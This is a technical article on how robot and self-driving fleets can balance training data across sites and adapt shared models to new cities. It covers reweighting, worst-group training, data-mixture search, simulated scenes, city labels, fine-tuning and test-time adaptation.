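Reweighting works on the recordings that a company already has. If site i has a share qᵢ of the pool and a share rᵢ of the work, each of its recordings gets the weight

wᵢ = rᵢ / qᵢ

Suppose site i supplies a share qᵢ of the data and does a share rᵢ of the work. If each of its examples is weighted by rᵢ / qᵢ, the weighted loss over the pool equals the loss over the work, because qᵢ × (rᵢ / qᵢ) = rᵢ. A site with 2% of the data and 20% of the work gets a weight of 10, and data from the other sites gets an average weight of about 0.82.

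Giving the small site more weight adds noise, because each of its recordings now counts ten times, including whatever was odd about that day's traffic. By a standard formula for weighted averages, the weighted pool is only as informative as an unweighted one 38% of its size. Many teams choose a compromise, such as the temperature sampling that Patil and colleagues used for robot arms. It draws from each site in proportion to q^(1/T), where q is the site's share of the data. With T = 2, Las Vegas's share of NAVSIM's training data would fall from 74% to 49%, and Singapore's would rise from 6% to 14%.

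Weighting some training examples more heavily can also lose its effect as training continues. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018), networks learned to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each, with one class counting up to 256 times as much as the other. The weighting made a clear difference early in training, but after 1,000 passes over the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. Networks trained with different weightings agreed on 82% of the test images on average, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting values (78%).

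This happens because a large network can eventually get every training example right. Once it makes no mistakes, a heavier penalty for mistakes has little effect. The boundary between cats and dogs then depends mainly on the examples closest to it, whatever their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later worked out the theory in detail. Byrd and Lipton found that penalising large parameter values restored some of the weights' effect, as did batch normalisation, a common method of rescaling signals inside a network. But an engineer would then have to tune an unrelated setting to get the intended weighting.

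The result may apply only partly to fleets. If junctions in two cities look identical but have different correct speeds, no network can fit both, so the weights keep their effect however long training lasts. A model that sees each of millions of recordings only a few times may also never fit them all. The weights' effect is more likely to fade for a small site whose few clips the model sees repeatedly.

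### Training for the worst site

Fixed weights require someone to decide how much each site matters. Worst-group training replaces that decision with a rule: at every step, concentrate on the group with the highest loss. The goal is to find the model parameters θ that minimise

max(L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, Lₙ(θ))

where Lᵢ is the average loss on group i. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested it on data with a built-in shortcut. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds when most waterbirds in the training pictures appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 pictures showed a waterbird on land. The other tasks were to recognise hair colour, with few blond men in the data, and to judge whether two sentences contradict each other.

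With the usual settings, worst-group training helped little on two of the three tasks. The networks fitted every group almost perfectly in training, so there was no worst group left to improve, but they failed on new examples from the rare groups. The method worked well once the researchers kept the networks from fitting the training data so closely, for example by stopping training early.

| Task | Average, ordinary training | Worst group, ordinary training | Average, worst-group training | Worst group, worst-group training |
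|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Accuracy on the worst group rose by 12 to 47 points, and average accuracy fell by one to four. (The worst-group columns use early stopping.) On the bird data, a strong penalty on large parameter values gave a better trade-off. It reached 84.6% on the worst group and lowered the average by less than a point.

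In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that balancing the groups by discarding or reweighting data matched the best specialised methods and trained faster. They also found that group labels matter most when choosing between finished models and much less during training. Fleets already have such labels, because every recording comes with a location. A company could begin by holding back test recordings from each site and releasing the model that performs best on its worst site.

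*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data from larger groups can reduce error on the worst-performing group when groups contain extreme examples. A larger group will contain more of these examples, which can shift the model's decision boundary toward the smaller group and cause errors there. The proof covers simple classifiers, so a fleet operator would need much stronger evidence before deleting most of the data from an overrepresented city such as Phoenix.

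### Re-Mix and robot arms

Worst-group training has an awkward weakness in robotics. A site can have a high loss because its recordings are messy, for example because its operators all did the job differently. No amount of attention will fix that. Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Mix*, avoid the problem by comparing each loss with that of a reference model trained on the ordinary pool. Their method looks for

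min over θ, max over α, of α₁[L₁(θ) − L₁(ref)] + … + αₖ[Lₖ(θ) − Lₖ(ref)]

The α's are dataset weights that add up to one. A dataset's weight rises while the model still lags behind the reference on it and falls once the model has caught up. The team then uses the average weights to train a new model in the normal way.

*ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) illustrates the difference with two datasets. On dataset A, which is noisy, the model and the reference both have a loss of 0.90, the lowest achievable. On dataset B, the model's loss is 0.60 and the reference's is 0.50. Ordinary worst-group training would put all its weight on A and learn nothing. Comparing the model with the reference puts the weight on B instead, because the model lags the reference by 0.10 on B and by zero on A.

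Hejna and colleagues applied Re-Mix to 11 public robot datasets with 350,000 demonstrations, 88% of them from three sources. The resulting models did 38% better on new tasks than models trained in proportion to dataset size, and 32% better than models trained with weights chosen by experts. When the team kept only a quarter of the data, Re-Mix succeeded in 82.5% of trials, compared with 52.5% for the expert weights and 37.5% for proportional weights. Each figure comes from only 40 trials, but the differences are large.

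Re-Mix hardly made the pool more even, though. The effective number of datasets rose only from 3.5 to 3.8, and the largest dataset's share rose from 40.9% to 42.5%. The expert weights were the most even, with an effective number of 4.6, but did much worse. Re-Mix mainly halved the share of one large dataset, which a robot had collected on its own, and raised the share of a small dataset with pouring movements from 3% to 16%. This suggests that quality and relevance can matter more than balance. The small dataset's rise may have been partly luck, because Re-Mix tends to favour unusual movement data and the pouring happened to resemble one of the test tasks.

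A second experiment is closer to the case of several warehouses using the same robot. Hejna and colleagues split Bridge, a dataset from one type of arm, into 32 groups by scene. With the full dataset, Re-Mix made no notable difference, probably because the model could already fit every scene well. Its weights helped only when the team discarded most of the data. Reweighting sites may therefore help little if a supplier has uniform robots and plenty of recordings from each client.

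Sima and colleagues reduced the computation needed to search for weights by using a small model with 15 million trainable parameters. Their search takes 11 processor-hours, compared with 192 for a full-scale search with a 7-billion-parameter model. They tested the method on about 9,500 demonstrations of seven tasks, and half of the demonstrations were of table wiping.

| Method | Average success | Success on the worst task |
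|---|---|---|
| In proportion to data | 64.1% | 47.2% |
| Equal weights | 68.4% | 51.4% |
| Expert weights | 70.3% | 54.6% |
| Re-Mix | 74.8% | 65.4% |
| ProMix | 76.2% | 68.5% |

Even without a search, equal weights beat proportional ones by four points, so balancing helped here. But the search can go wrong. Without the reference model, success on the worst task fell to 54.2%. Without a term that keeps the weights spread out, nearly all the weight went to one task and the worst score dropped to 48.7%, lower than with equal weights.

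### When another source makes things worse

A supplier trying to improve a model at a weak site may make it worse by adding data from dissimilar sites. This has happened with hospital data, which is also pooled from places with different equipment, customs and patients. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, predicted deaths in intensive care at 12 American hospitals, using 1,500 patient stays from each for training. At hospital 199, a simple model trained on local data scored 0.842, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the score to 0.855, but adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826, even though the training set was four times as large.

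The researchers measured how similar two hospitals were by training a classifier to tell which one a record came from. The more confident the classifier's predictions, the less alike the hospitals are. This measure correlated only weakly (0.30) with the loss of accuracy, while differences in patients' age, sex and race did not reliably predict that loss. A robot company could run the same test on unlabelled clips from two cities before paying for annotation, but only as a first filter.

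Effects on the patient group with the lowest accuracy were inconsistent. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised that group's accuracy from 58% to 83% at one hospital and lowered it from 75% to 50% at another, though Shen and colleagues suspect that small samples explain the drop. *When More is Less* (2023) found that adding a second dataset reduced worst-group accuracy in 43% of cases, even when the new data came from the hospital used for testing. A model that can recognise the hospital may rely on how common a disease is there, much as a picking model may predict the product from the bin's appearance.

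Larger models may be hurt less by data from dissimilar sites. In one test by Shen and colleagues, adding data from even the three least similar hospitals slightly improved a neural network. The driving results also look better, since pooling all four NAVSIM cities helped the small ones a great deal and barely hurt performance in Las Vegas. For driving, adding a city usually seems to help a lot or do very little, but four cities are a small sample.

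### Simulated recordings

If a fleet never recorded snow, reweighting its data can't fill that gap. Simulated data might, and it is cheap to produce in bulk. *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoScale, a method for choosing which artificial scenes to add to a real dataset. AutoScale sorts driving scenes into 64 types, tests the planner on each type, adds artificial scenes that resemble the ones where the planner failed, and retrains it. The team ran five rounds of this process.

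Trained on 85,000 real scenes alone, DiffusionDrive scored 27.5 EPDMS on a set of deliberately hard tests. Adding 50,000 artificial scenes at random raised the score to 29.5, and adding 50,000 chosen by AutoScale raised it to 32.4. Adding 237,000 unselected scenes from one of the generators gave about the same score (32.6). On the ordinary NAVSIM test, the 50,000 chosen scenes helped much less, raising the score from 84.2 to 85.6. One reason for the difference may be that most of the hard test also consists of artificial images made with the same kind of technique, so the planner may have partly adapted to how they look.

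The software makes these scenes by rebuilding recorded NAVSIM streets in three dimensions and rendering them with the car on a different path, so none of them shows a new place. This is a good way to teach a planner to recover from a mistake on a street in Las Vegas, but it doesn't teach the planner anything about Denver. It could even increase the dominant city's influence if most of the reconstructions come from there.

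Waymo's world model, announced in February 2026, generates camera and lidar data together. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes and was trained on a huge range of videos. Because those videos come from far beyond Waymo's fleet, the world model can depict scenes that no Waymo car has encountered, such as a tornado or a snow-covered bridge.

A simulated blizzard can look realistic but still have important errors. The snowflakes may scatter laser pulses differently from real ones, the car may slide too far or not far enough, and the other drivers may behave like drivers in California. Engineers need real recordings of similar conditions to check these details, and the company has few of them. Simulation is therefore easiest to trust when it stays close to conditions the fleet has recorded, such as when it combines snow recorded in Michigan with Denver's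 street layout.

A company can test generated recordings on a city it already knows by withholding the real recordings from training and then measuring performance on them. *CityGen* reports a similar test for object detection. Its generated Boston-style images closed a little under half of the performance gap in Boston between a detector trained only on Singapore data and one trained on real data from both cities. Data for detection is easier to generate, though, because detection depends on how a street looks and not on how its drivers behave.

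### Who bears the cost?

Changing the mix to improve a small site can make the dominant site worse, and total failures can rise as a result. In the earlier example, one client has 95% of the picks and a 99% success rate, and a small client has an 80% success rate. In 1,000 picks, the robots fail 9.5 times at the large client and 10 times at the small one. Suppose a new mix raises the small client's success rate to 90% and lowers the large client's to 98%. The worst site improves by ten points, but total failures rise from 19.5 to 24. With the same gain at the small client, total failures fall only if the large client's success rate drops by less than about half a point.

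The large client would notice that its failures have doubled. It also supplied most of the recordings and probably most of the revenue. The choice is harder for robotaxis, because making people in Denver safer may put people in Phoenix at higher risk of injury. An operator could defend a small loss of safety in a city that is already very safe, but residents of that city have no say in the choice and, with today's disclosures, no way to find out about it.

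The published experiments provide little evidence of how large such losses are. Sima and colleagues list success rates for the five smaller tasks only, but their averages imply the combined result for the two largest, table wiping and mug handling. Mean success on these two was about 80.5% with equal weights, 80.2% with Re-Mix and 74.9% with ProMix. ProMix's worst task must also be one of the two, since all five smaller ones scored above 72%. ProMix had the best average and the best worst case, but it seems to have lowered success on the tasks with the most data by more than five points compared with equal weights or Re-Mix. Oddly, these tasks did no better under proportional sampling (74.7%), even though it gave them a large share of the training.

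Changing the mix should do the least harm when more data from the dominant site would no longer improve the score there. If another thousand Las Vegas clips would barely help even in Las Vegas, using Pittsburgh clips instead does little harm. A company can check this before it changes the mix by removing a tenth of the dominant site's recordings, retraining, and seeing whether the score there changes. It can also decide in advance to reject any mix that lowers any site's score by more than a set amount, such as half a point, even if the average improves.

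## Can the shared model be adapted to each place?

A company that has improved its pooled data as far as it can may still want the model to behave differently in Singapore and in Boston. The methods for doing this differ mainly in what data they need from the new place, from hours of recorded driving to nothing collected in advance.

### A city label

AnyD, which Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Learning to Drive Anywhere*, needs the most local data because it learns from recorded driving in every city where it will work. The team trained it on about 245,000 samples from Argoverse 2, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, which together cover Singapore and ten American cities.

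The network receives a camera image, the car's speed, a command to turn or go straight, and a label for the city. It learns a list of 512 numbers for each city. An attention module combines these numbers with the image to set how much each of 512 image features affects the plan. The same image can therefore lead to different plans in different cities.

Two extra terms in the training loss deal with uneven data. The network plans a path for every possible command, and the first term penalises it unless the plan for the recorded command is closer to the driver's path than the other plans. This gives the turning commands some training from every recording, which matters because the data contained four times as much straight driving as turning. The second term trains the network to process recordings from the same city similarly and recordings from different cities differently.

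The planner's L2 error over the next 2.5 seconds, averaged over cities with equal weight, was 1.16 m without the label or the extra loss terms. Adding the label through the attention module lowered the error to 1.09 m, and adding the extra loss terms lowered it to 1.05 m. The error fell in all 11 cities, though only from 1.41 to 1.40 m in Mountain View. It fell a little less than average in Singapore, perhaps because the side of the road that traffic uses is usually visible without a label. In a simulator with one left-hand-traffic town, AnyD scored 0.50 out of 1 for driving, compared with 0.36 for an older planner, but success rates stayed low.

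Cities with little data benefited less from the extra capacity. Going from one attention head to three cut the error by 0.11 m in cities with more than 10,000 frames and by 0.05 m in the others. With five heads, the cities with less data did no better than with one.

Zhu and colleagues then added Guangzhou, from a Chinese dataset, and continued training on all 12 cities. AnyD's average error in the original 11 barely changed, from 1.05 to 1.04 m, while the older planner's rose from 1.24 to 1.33 m. In Guangzhou, the two planners had similar errors, at 0.84 and 0.87 m. The label may have kept AnyD's error from rising in the original cities, but the two planners also have different architectures. A fairer test would have compared AnyD's planner with and without the label.

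One variant could suit warehouse customers who refuse to pool their recordings. Each city trained the network on its own data and shared the updated parameters, but not its recordings or its list of 512 numbers. The average error was 0.98 m, better than with pooled recordings, but the error rose from 1.16 to 1.50 m in Austin and from 1.31 to 1.54 m in Palo Alto.

A label doesn't help at an unseen site, because the network has learned no numbers for it. The company could use the numbers for a similar city, but Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *To Route or to Adapt?*, found little to gain from this kind of choice. Their planner had a shared core and four small sets of extra parameters, called adapters, one for each training area. In three new areas in Japan, they tried eight ways of choosing or combining adapters scene by scene. None beat always using the Nagoya adapter. Even a perfect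 choice for every scene would have improved the average score of 13.7 m by only 0.9 m.

That score is the planned path's maximum sideways distance from the line of the starting lane over eight seconds. It is crude because even a correct turn worsens it. By this measure, the adapter from the nearest area was not reliably the best. In a dense urban district close to the Hongo training area, the Hongo adapter did worst of the four.

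### Fine-tuning on local recordings

Fine-tuning starts with a model trained elsewhere, so it can work with less local driving data. Yasarla and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with their own method, RoCA. RoCA stores about 7,000 recorded paths, each with a learned summary of the kind of scene it suits. Given a new scene, a Gaussian process (a statistical method that predicts from similar examples) blends the paths whose scenes are most similar to the new one and estimates how uncertain the result is.

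The planner can then learn from these blended paths, so RoCA can adapt it using camera images from the new city, without a record of where the driver went. If the driver's path is available, RoCA uses that too. The table gives L2 errors in the new city, in metres.

| Training | VAD-T, Boston to Singapore | VAD-T, Singapore to Boston | SparseDrive-S, Boston to Singapore | SparseDrive-S, Singapore to Boston |
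|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| RoCA in the first city only | 1.18 | 1.01 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| RoCA with local images | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with drivers' paths | 1.19 | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| RoCA with drivers' paths | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

For SparseDrive-S, images alone achieved 95% of the improvement that ordinary fine-tuning got from the drivers' paths in Boston, but only 54% in Singapore. For VAD-T, images alone beat ordinary fine-tuning in both cities, but this reflects the weakness of the fine-tuning as much as the strength of RoCA. Fine-tuning on all the local recordings lowered VAD-T's error by just 0.05 m, leaving it well above the 0.91 m that the same planner reached when it trained on both cities from the start.

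A few minutes of driving data from a city can reduce a model's error there, but the size of the reduction depends on the city and the training method. Yasarla and colleagues tested this with 5% of each city's training samples, or roughly five or six minutes of driving. Ordinary fine-tuning of SparseDrive-S on a random 5% lowered the error from 1.01 to 0.77 m in Boston, but only from 0.90 to 0.89 m in Singapore. RoCA, trained on the 5% for which its uncertainty was highest, lowered the error to 0.62 m in Boston and 0.67 m in Singapore. With 15%, it reached 0.51 m in Boston, the same as with all the data. The choice of samples explains only a small part of RoCA's advantage, because RoCA reached 0.64 m in Boston and 0.71 m in Singapore with a random 5%.

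### Forgetting the old sites

The RoCA comparison covers only the new city. Fine-tuning on the new recordings can also erase what a model learned elsewhere, because that training doesn't penalise errors on the old ones.

Li and colleagues measured this damage with 20 scenes from a suburban district. The scenes had maps and routes but no recorded driving, and the planner trained on a score for progress, comfort, safety and staying on the route. Training on these scenes alone cut the average sideways offset in the three new areas from 12.4 m to between 4 and 6 m, depending on the method. But the offsets in the four original areas rose by a combined 17 to 38 m.

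Replay largely prevented the damage. When the team mixed in 200 scenes from the original areas, the combined rise in those areas was only 0.9 m, and the offset in the new areas was 6.9 m. Penalising changes to the parameters that mattered most for the original areas worked less well, with a rise of 4.7 m and an offset of 8.2 m. Replay requires the company to keep old recordings, so a warehouse supplier could use only those that its contracts let it retain.

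Forgetting matters less if the fine-tuned model will be used only in the new city. If Denver's cars run a version that has become worse at driving in Phoenix, the cars in Phoenix are unaffected. But Denver's version may also lose a skill that the local recordings didn't cover and that its cars will eventually need, such as dealing with a flooded road.

The gains in the new areas may not be purely local either. Most of the original offset came from an open park, so much of the improvement was probably there, even though none of the 20 scenes came from the park. The scenes contained no other road users, so the test provides no evidence about collisions.

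A separate experiment in the same paper shows that such offsets can be misleading. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a planner on three cities from nuPlan, a large driving dataset, and tested it in the fourth. In Singapore, the offset fell from 8.6 to 5.6 m. But in a closed-loop simulator with reactive traffic, the driving score dropped from 0.86 to 0.60, and the score for staying on the road from 0.97 to 0.76. The closed-loop driving score also fell in the other three cities.

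### A map and a simulator

NOMAD, the method in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, needs no examples of human driving in the new city. It builds a simulator from a lane-level map, speed limits and a rough estimate of traffic density. A program places cars on the map and gives each one a destination.

Copies of the same model then drive all the cars, an approach called self-play. Each copy earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for hitting another vehicle or leaving the road. Another penalty keeps the model close to the version that learned from human drivers in the first city. Cars trained by self-play alone still reached their destinations but drove less like humans. Training took a billion simulated steps and 72 hours of processor time on A100 chips.

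The main test moved a model from Boston to Singapore. A trial counted as a success if the car came within two metres of its destination in nine seconds. The Boston model succeeded in 42% of trials, and a model trained to imitate drivers in 3,200 Singapore scenes succeeded in 55%. NOMAD succeeded in 87% to 94%, depending on when training stopped. Averaged over five runs, the share of trials that failed after the car left the road fell from 36% to 1%.

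The Boston model succeeded in only 56% of trials in Boston, and its success rate fell by 14 points in Singapore. NOMAD gained about 50 points, far more than that drop. Most of the gain must therefore come from practice making a weak driver competent, and the rest from the new map. The map does matter, because the same amount of practice on Boston's streets helped much less in Singapore.

When the team also mirrored Singapore's maps so that traffic kept right, the Boston model's success rate rose by less than two points. Driving on the left therefore explains little of the loss in this simulator, and road layout, lane width and traffic probably explain more. Adding recordings of Singapore drivers to the self-play training improved only modestly on NOMAD.

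Several features of the test make NOMAD's task easier than real driving:

- The model receives the positions of nearby vehicles and road edges directly, so it doesn't have to recognise anything in a camera image.
- In the main test, copies of the model also drove the other vehicles, so it never had to deal with the habits of Singapore's drivers.
- The training maps and test scenes came from the same district, One-North. An operator would have the map too, but the results don't show how well the model would drive in the rest of the city.
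- The team estimated speed limits and traffic density from recordings, though an operator could get both from other sources.

A map also leaves out customs and many rules. Some of these are written down, and *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) reports that giving a model the country's traffic handbook made its answers to questions about local driving much more accurate. The team then trained one model on the rules of six countries by having it imitate the answers it gave when it had the handbook. Such a model has to infer from the scene which rules apply. Answering questions is also very different from controlling a car, and a handbook is unlikely to explain customs such as the Pittsburgh left.

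### Adjusting the model while it drives

Test-time adaptation needs no preparation before the car arrives. In Fang and colleagues' version, the planner changes slightly as new camera frames come in. Each adjustment aims to make the model more confident about the objects it detects and to bring the position it had planned for the present moment closer to the car's actual position. The program keeps an adjustment only if it reduces the position error. In the SparseDrive model, only 7,680 of 86 million parameters can change, and an adjustment takes about 18 milliseconds on a data-centre processor.

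For the planner trained only in Boston, adaptation cut the L2 error in One-North from 1.06 to 0.90 m, which closed 36% of the gap to its Boston error of 0.61 m. It closed 21% of the gap in Queenstown (1.08 to 0.98 m) and only 10% in Holland Village (1.32 to 1.25 m), where the initial error was highest. The collision rate fell from 0.45% to 0.25% in One-North, but only from 0.51% to 0.47% in Holland Village.

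Even these gains may depend on a human driver. A person drove the car in the nuScenes recordings, so comparing the planned and actual positions shows the planner, after a short delay, what someone who knows how to drive in Singapore did. If the planner were in control, the car would mostly go where the planner sent it, even if that was wrong, and the comparison would reveal much less. The method might therefore be most useful during supervised test drives. It did raise the driving scores of five planners in a closed-loop test with noisy images, but that test had only ten routes and didn't involve a new city.

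The method also discards its changes at the end of each short scene. This limits the damage from a bad adjustment, but it prevents adaptation to the city from building up across scenes.

Without such safeguards, adaptation can produce useless plans that score well. Li and colleagues tried an older method, TENT, which lowered the sideways offset to 3.4 metres by planning almost the same path in every scene. Another network, which adjusted the planner according to location, kept the offset low by moving the car only 12 metres in eight seconds.

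The next table compares the methods on the move from Boston to Singapore. The RoCA and test-time rows use different versions of SparseDrive, so the improvements are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Needed from Singapore | Before | After | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCA, all recordings | Images and drivers' paths | 0.90 m | 0.49 m | None |
| RoCA, selected 5% | A few minutes of the same | 0.90 m | 0.67 m | 0.49 m with all recordings |
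| RoCA, images only | Images | 0.90 m | 0.71 m | 0.49 m with drivers' paths |
| NOMAD | Map, speed limits, traffic density | 42% success | 87% to 94% success | 88% for replayed human driving |
| Test-time adaptation, One-North | Images and the car's motion as it drives | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 0.61 m in Boston |

The replayed human drivers fail 12% of NOMAD's trials because the simulator reproduces their movements in coarse steps, so a score above 88% doesn't mean NOMAD drives better than people.

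### One general model or local parts?

Some argue that companies should train a single general model on ever more varied data, as Wayve does, while others argue that they should keep a shared core and add a small part for each place. The two approaches can be similar in practice. For example, AnyD is a single network with 24 million parameters, and only 512 numbers are specific to each city.

The general model has the advantage at unseen sites, which have no local part. Li and colleagues obtained one of their largest improvements without any local scenes. They fine-tuned the shared core on distorted versions of the old scenes, rotating lanes by up to 45 degrees, bending them and deleting some of their edges. With one of the existing adapters attached, the fine-tuned core had an offset of 11.1 m in the open park, compared with 31.9 m for the usual choice of adapter. The original core did badly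 without an adapter, so a company can't assume that a core trained alongside local parts will be a safe fallback at sites without one.

In *Dreaming Across Towns*, Khanzada and Kwon (2026) discouraged a model from encoding which town it was in, the opposite of adding a city label. They trained it in two simulated towns while a second network learned to identify the town from the model's internal features, and the training penalised features that made this easy. The model also learned to predict a summary of what its camera would show next. It completed 37% of routes in one unfamiliar town and 86% in another, the highest averages among the comparable models they tested. Models trained with only one of the two techniques did not do as well.

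The roads in that test had no other traffic, and the two results differ so much that the choice of test town clearly matters. Hiding the town can also remove the only cue that would settle a conflict like the one at the two identical junctions.

That kind of conflict is the best argument for local parts, and AnyD has the cleanest evidence for them. With the same recordings and planner, adding the city label through the attention module cut the average error by 6%. The gain is modest, and the module also made the network slightly larger.

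The results from Yasarla and colleagues allow another rough comparison, between one planner trained on both cities and separate versions adapted to each. With RoCA, the separate SparseDrive-S versions had errors of 0.49 and 0.51 m, compared with 0.63 m across the two cities for the joint version. For VAD-T, the joint version had the lower error, at 0.76 m compared with 0.95 and 0.89 m for the separate versions. The better strategy may therefore depend on the planner. Li and colleagues didn't test a single model trained on all their areas, so their results can't show which of the two positions is right either.

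Nearly all of this evidence comes from small public datasets, and most of it from open-loop tests. The small datasets may make local adaptation look more useful than it would be for a commercial fleet. A shared model trained on a fleet's larger and more varied data could gain less from local parts, except where places require different behaviour.

Local versions also make safety harder to establish. Suppose a fleet drives 14 million miles, spread evenly over 14 areas, without a certain kind of incident. If every car runs the same model, the fleet's overall rate is at most 0.21 per million miles, at 95% confidence. If each area has an unrelated model, each model has only a million miles of evidence, and the limit for each is 3 per million miles. Versions with a common core fall in between, because experience with the core counts for all of them. Engineers still have to check each local part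 and how it works with every new core.

Giving each city its own part of the model makes repairs easier to contain. If an update to Denver's part turns out badly, the company can withdraw it without changing anything in Phoenix. With a single model, a fix for Denver changes the software in every city, so the company has to test it in all of them before release.
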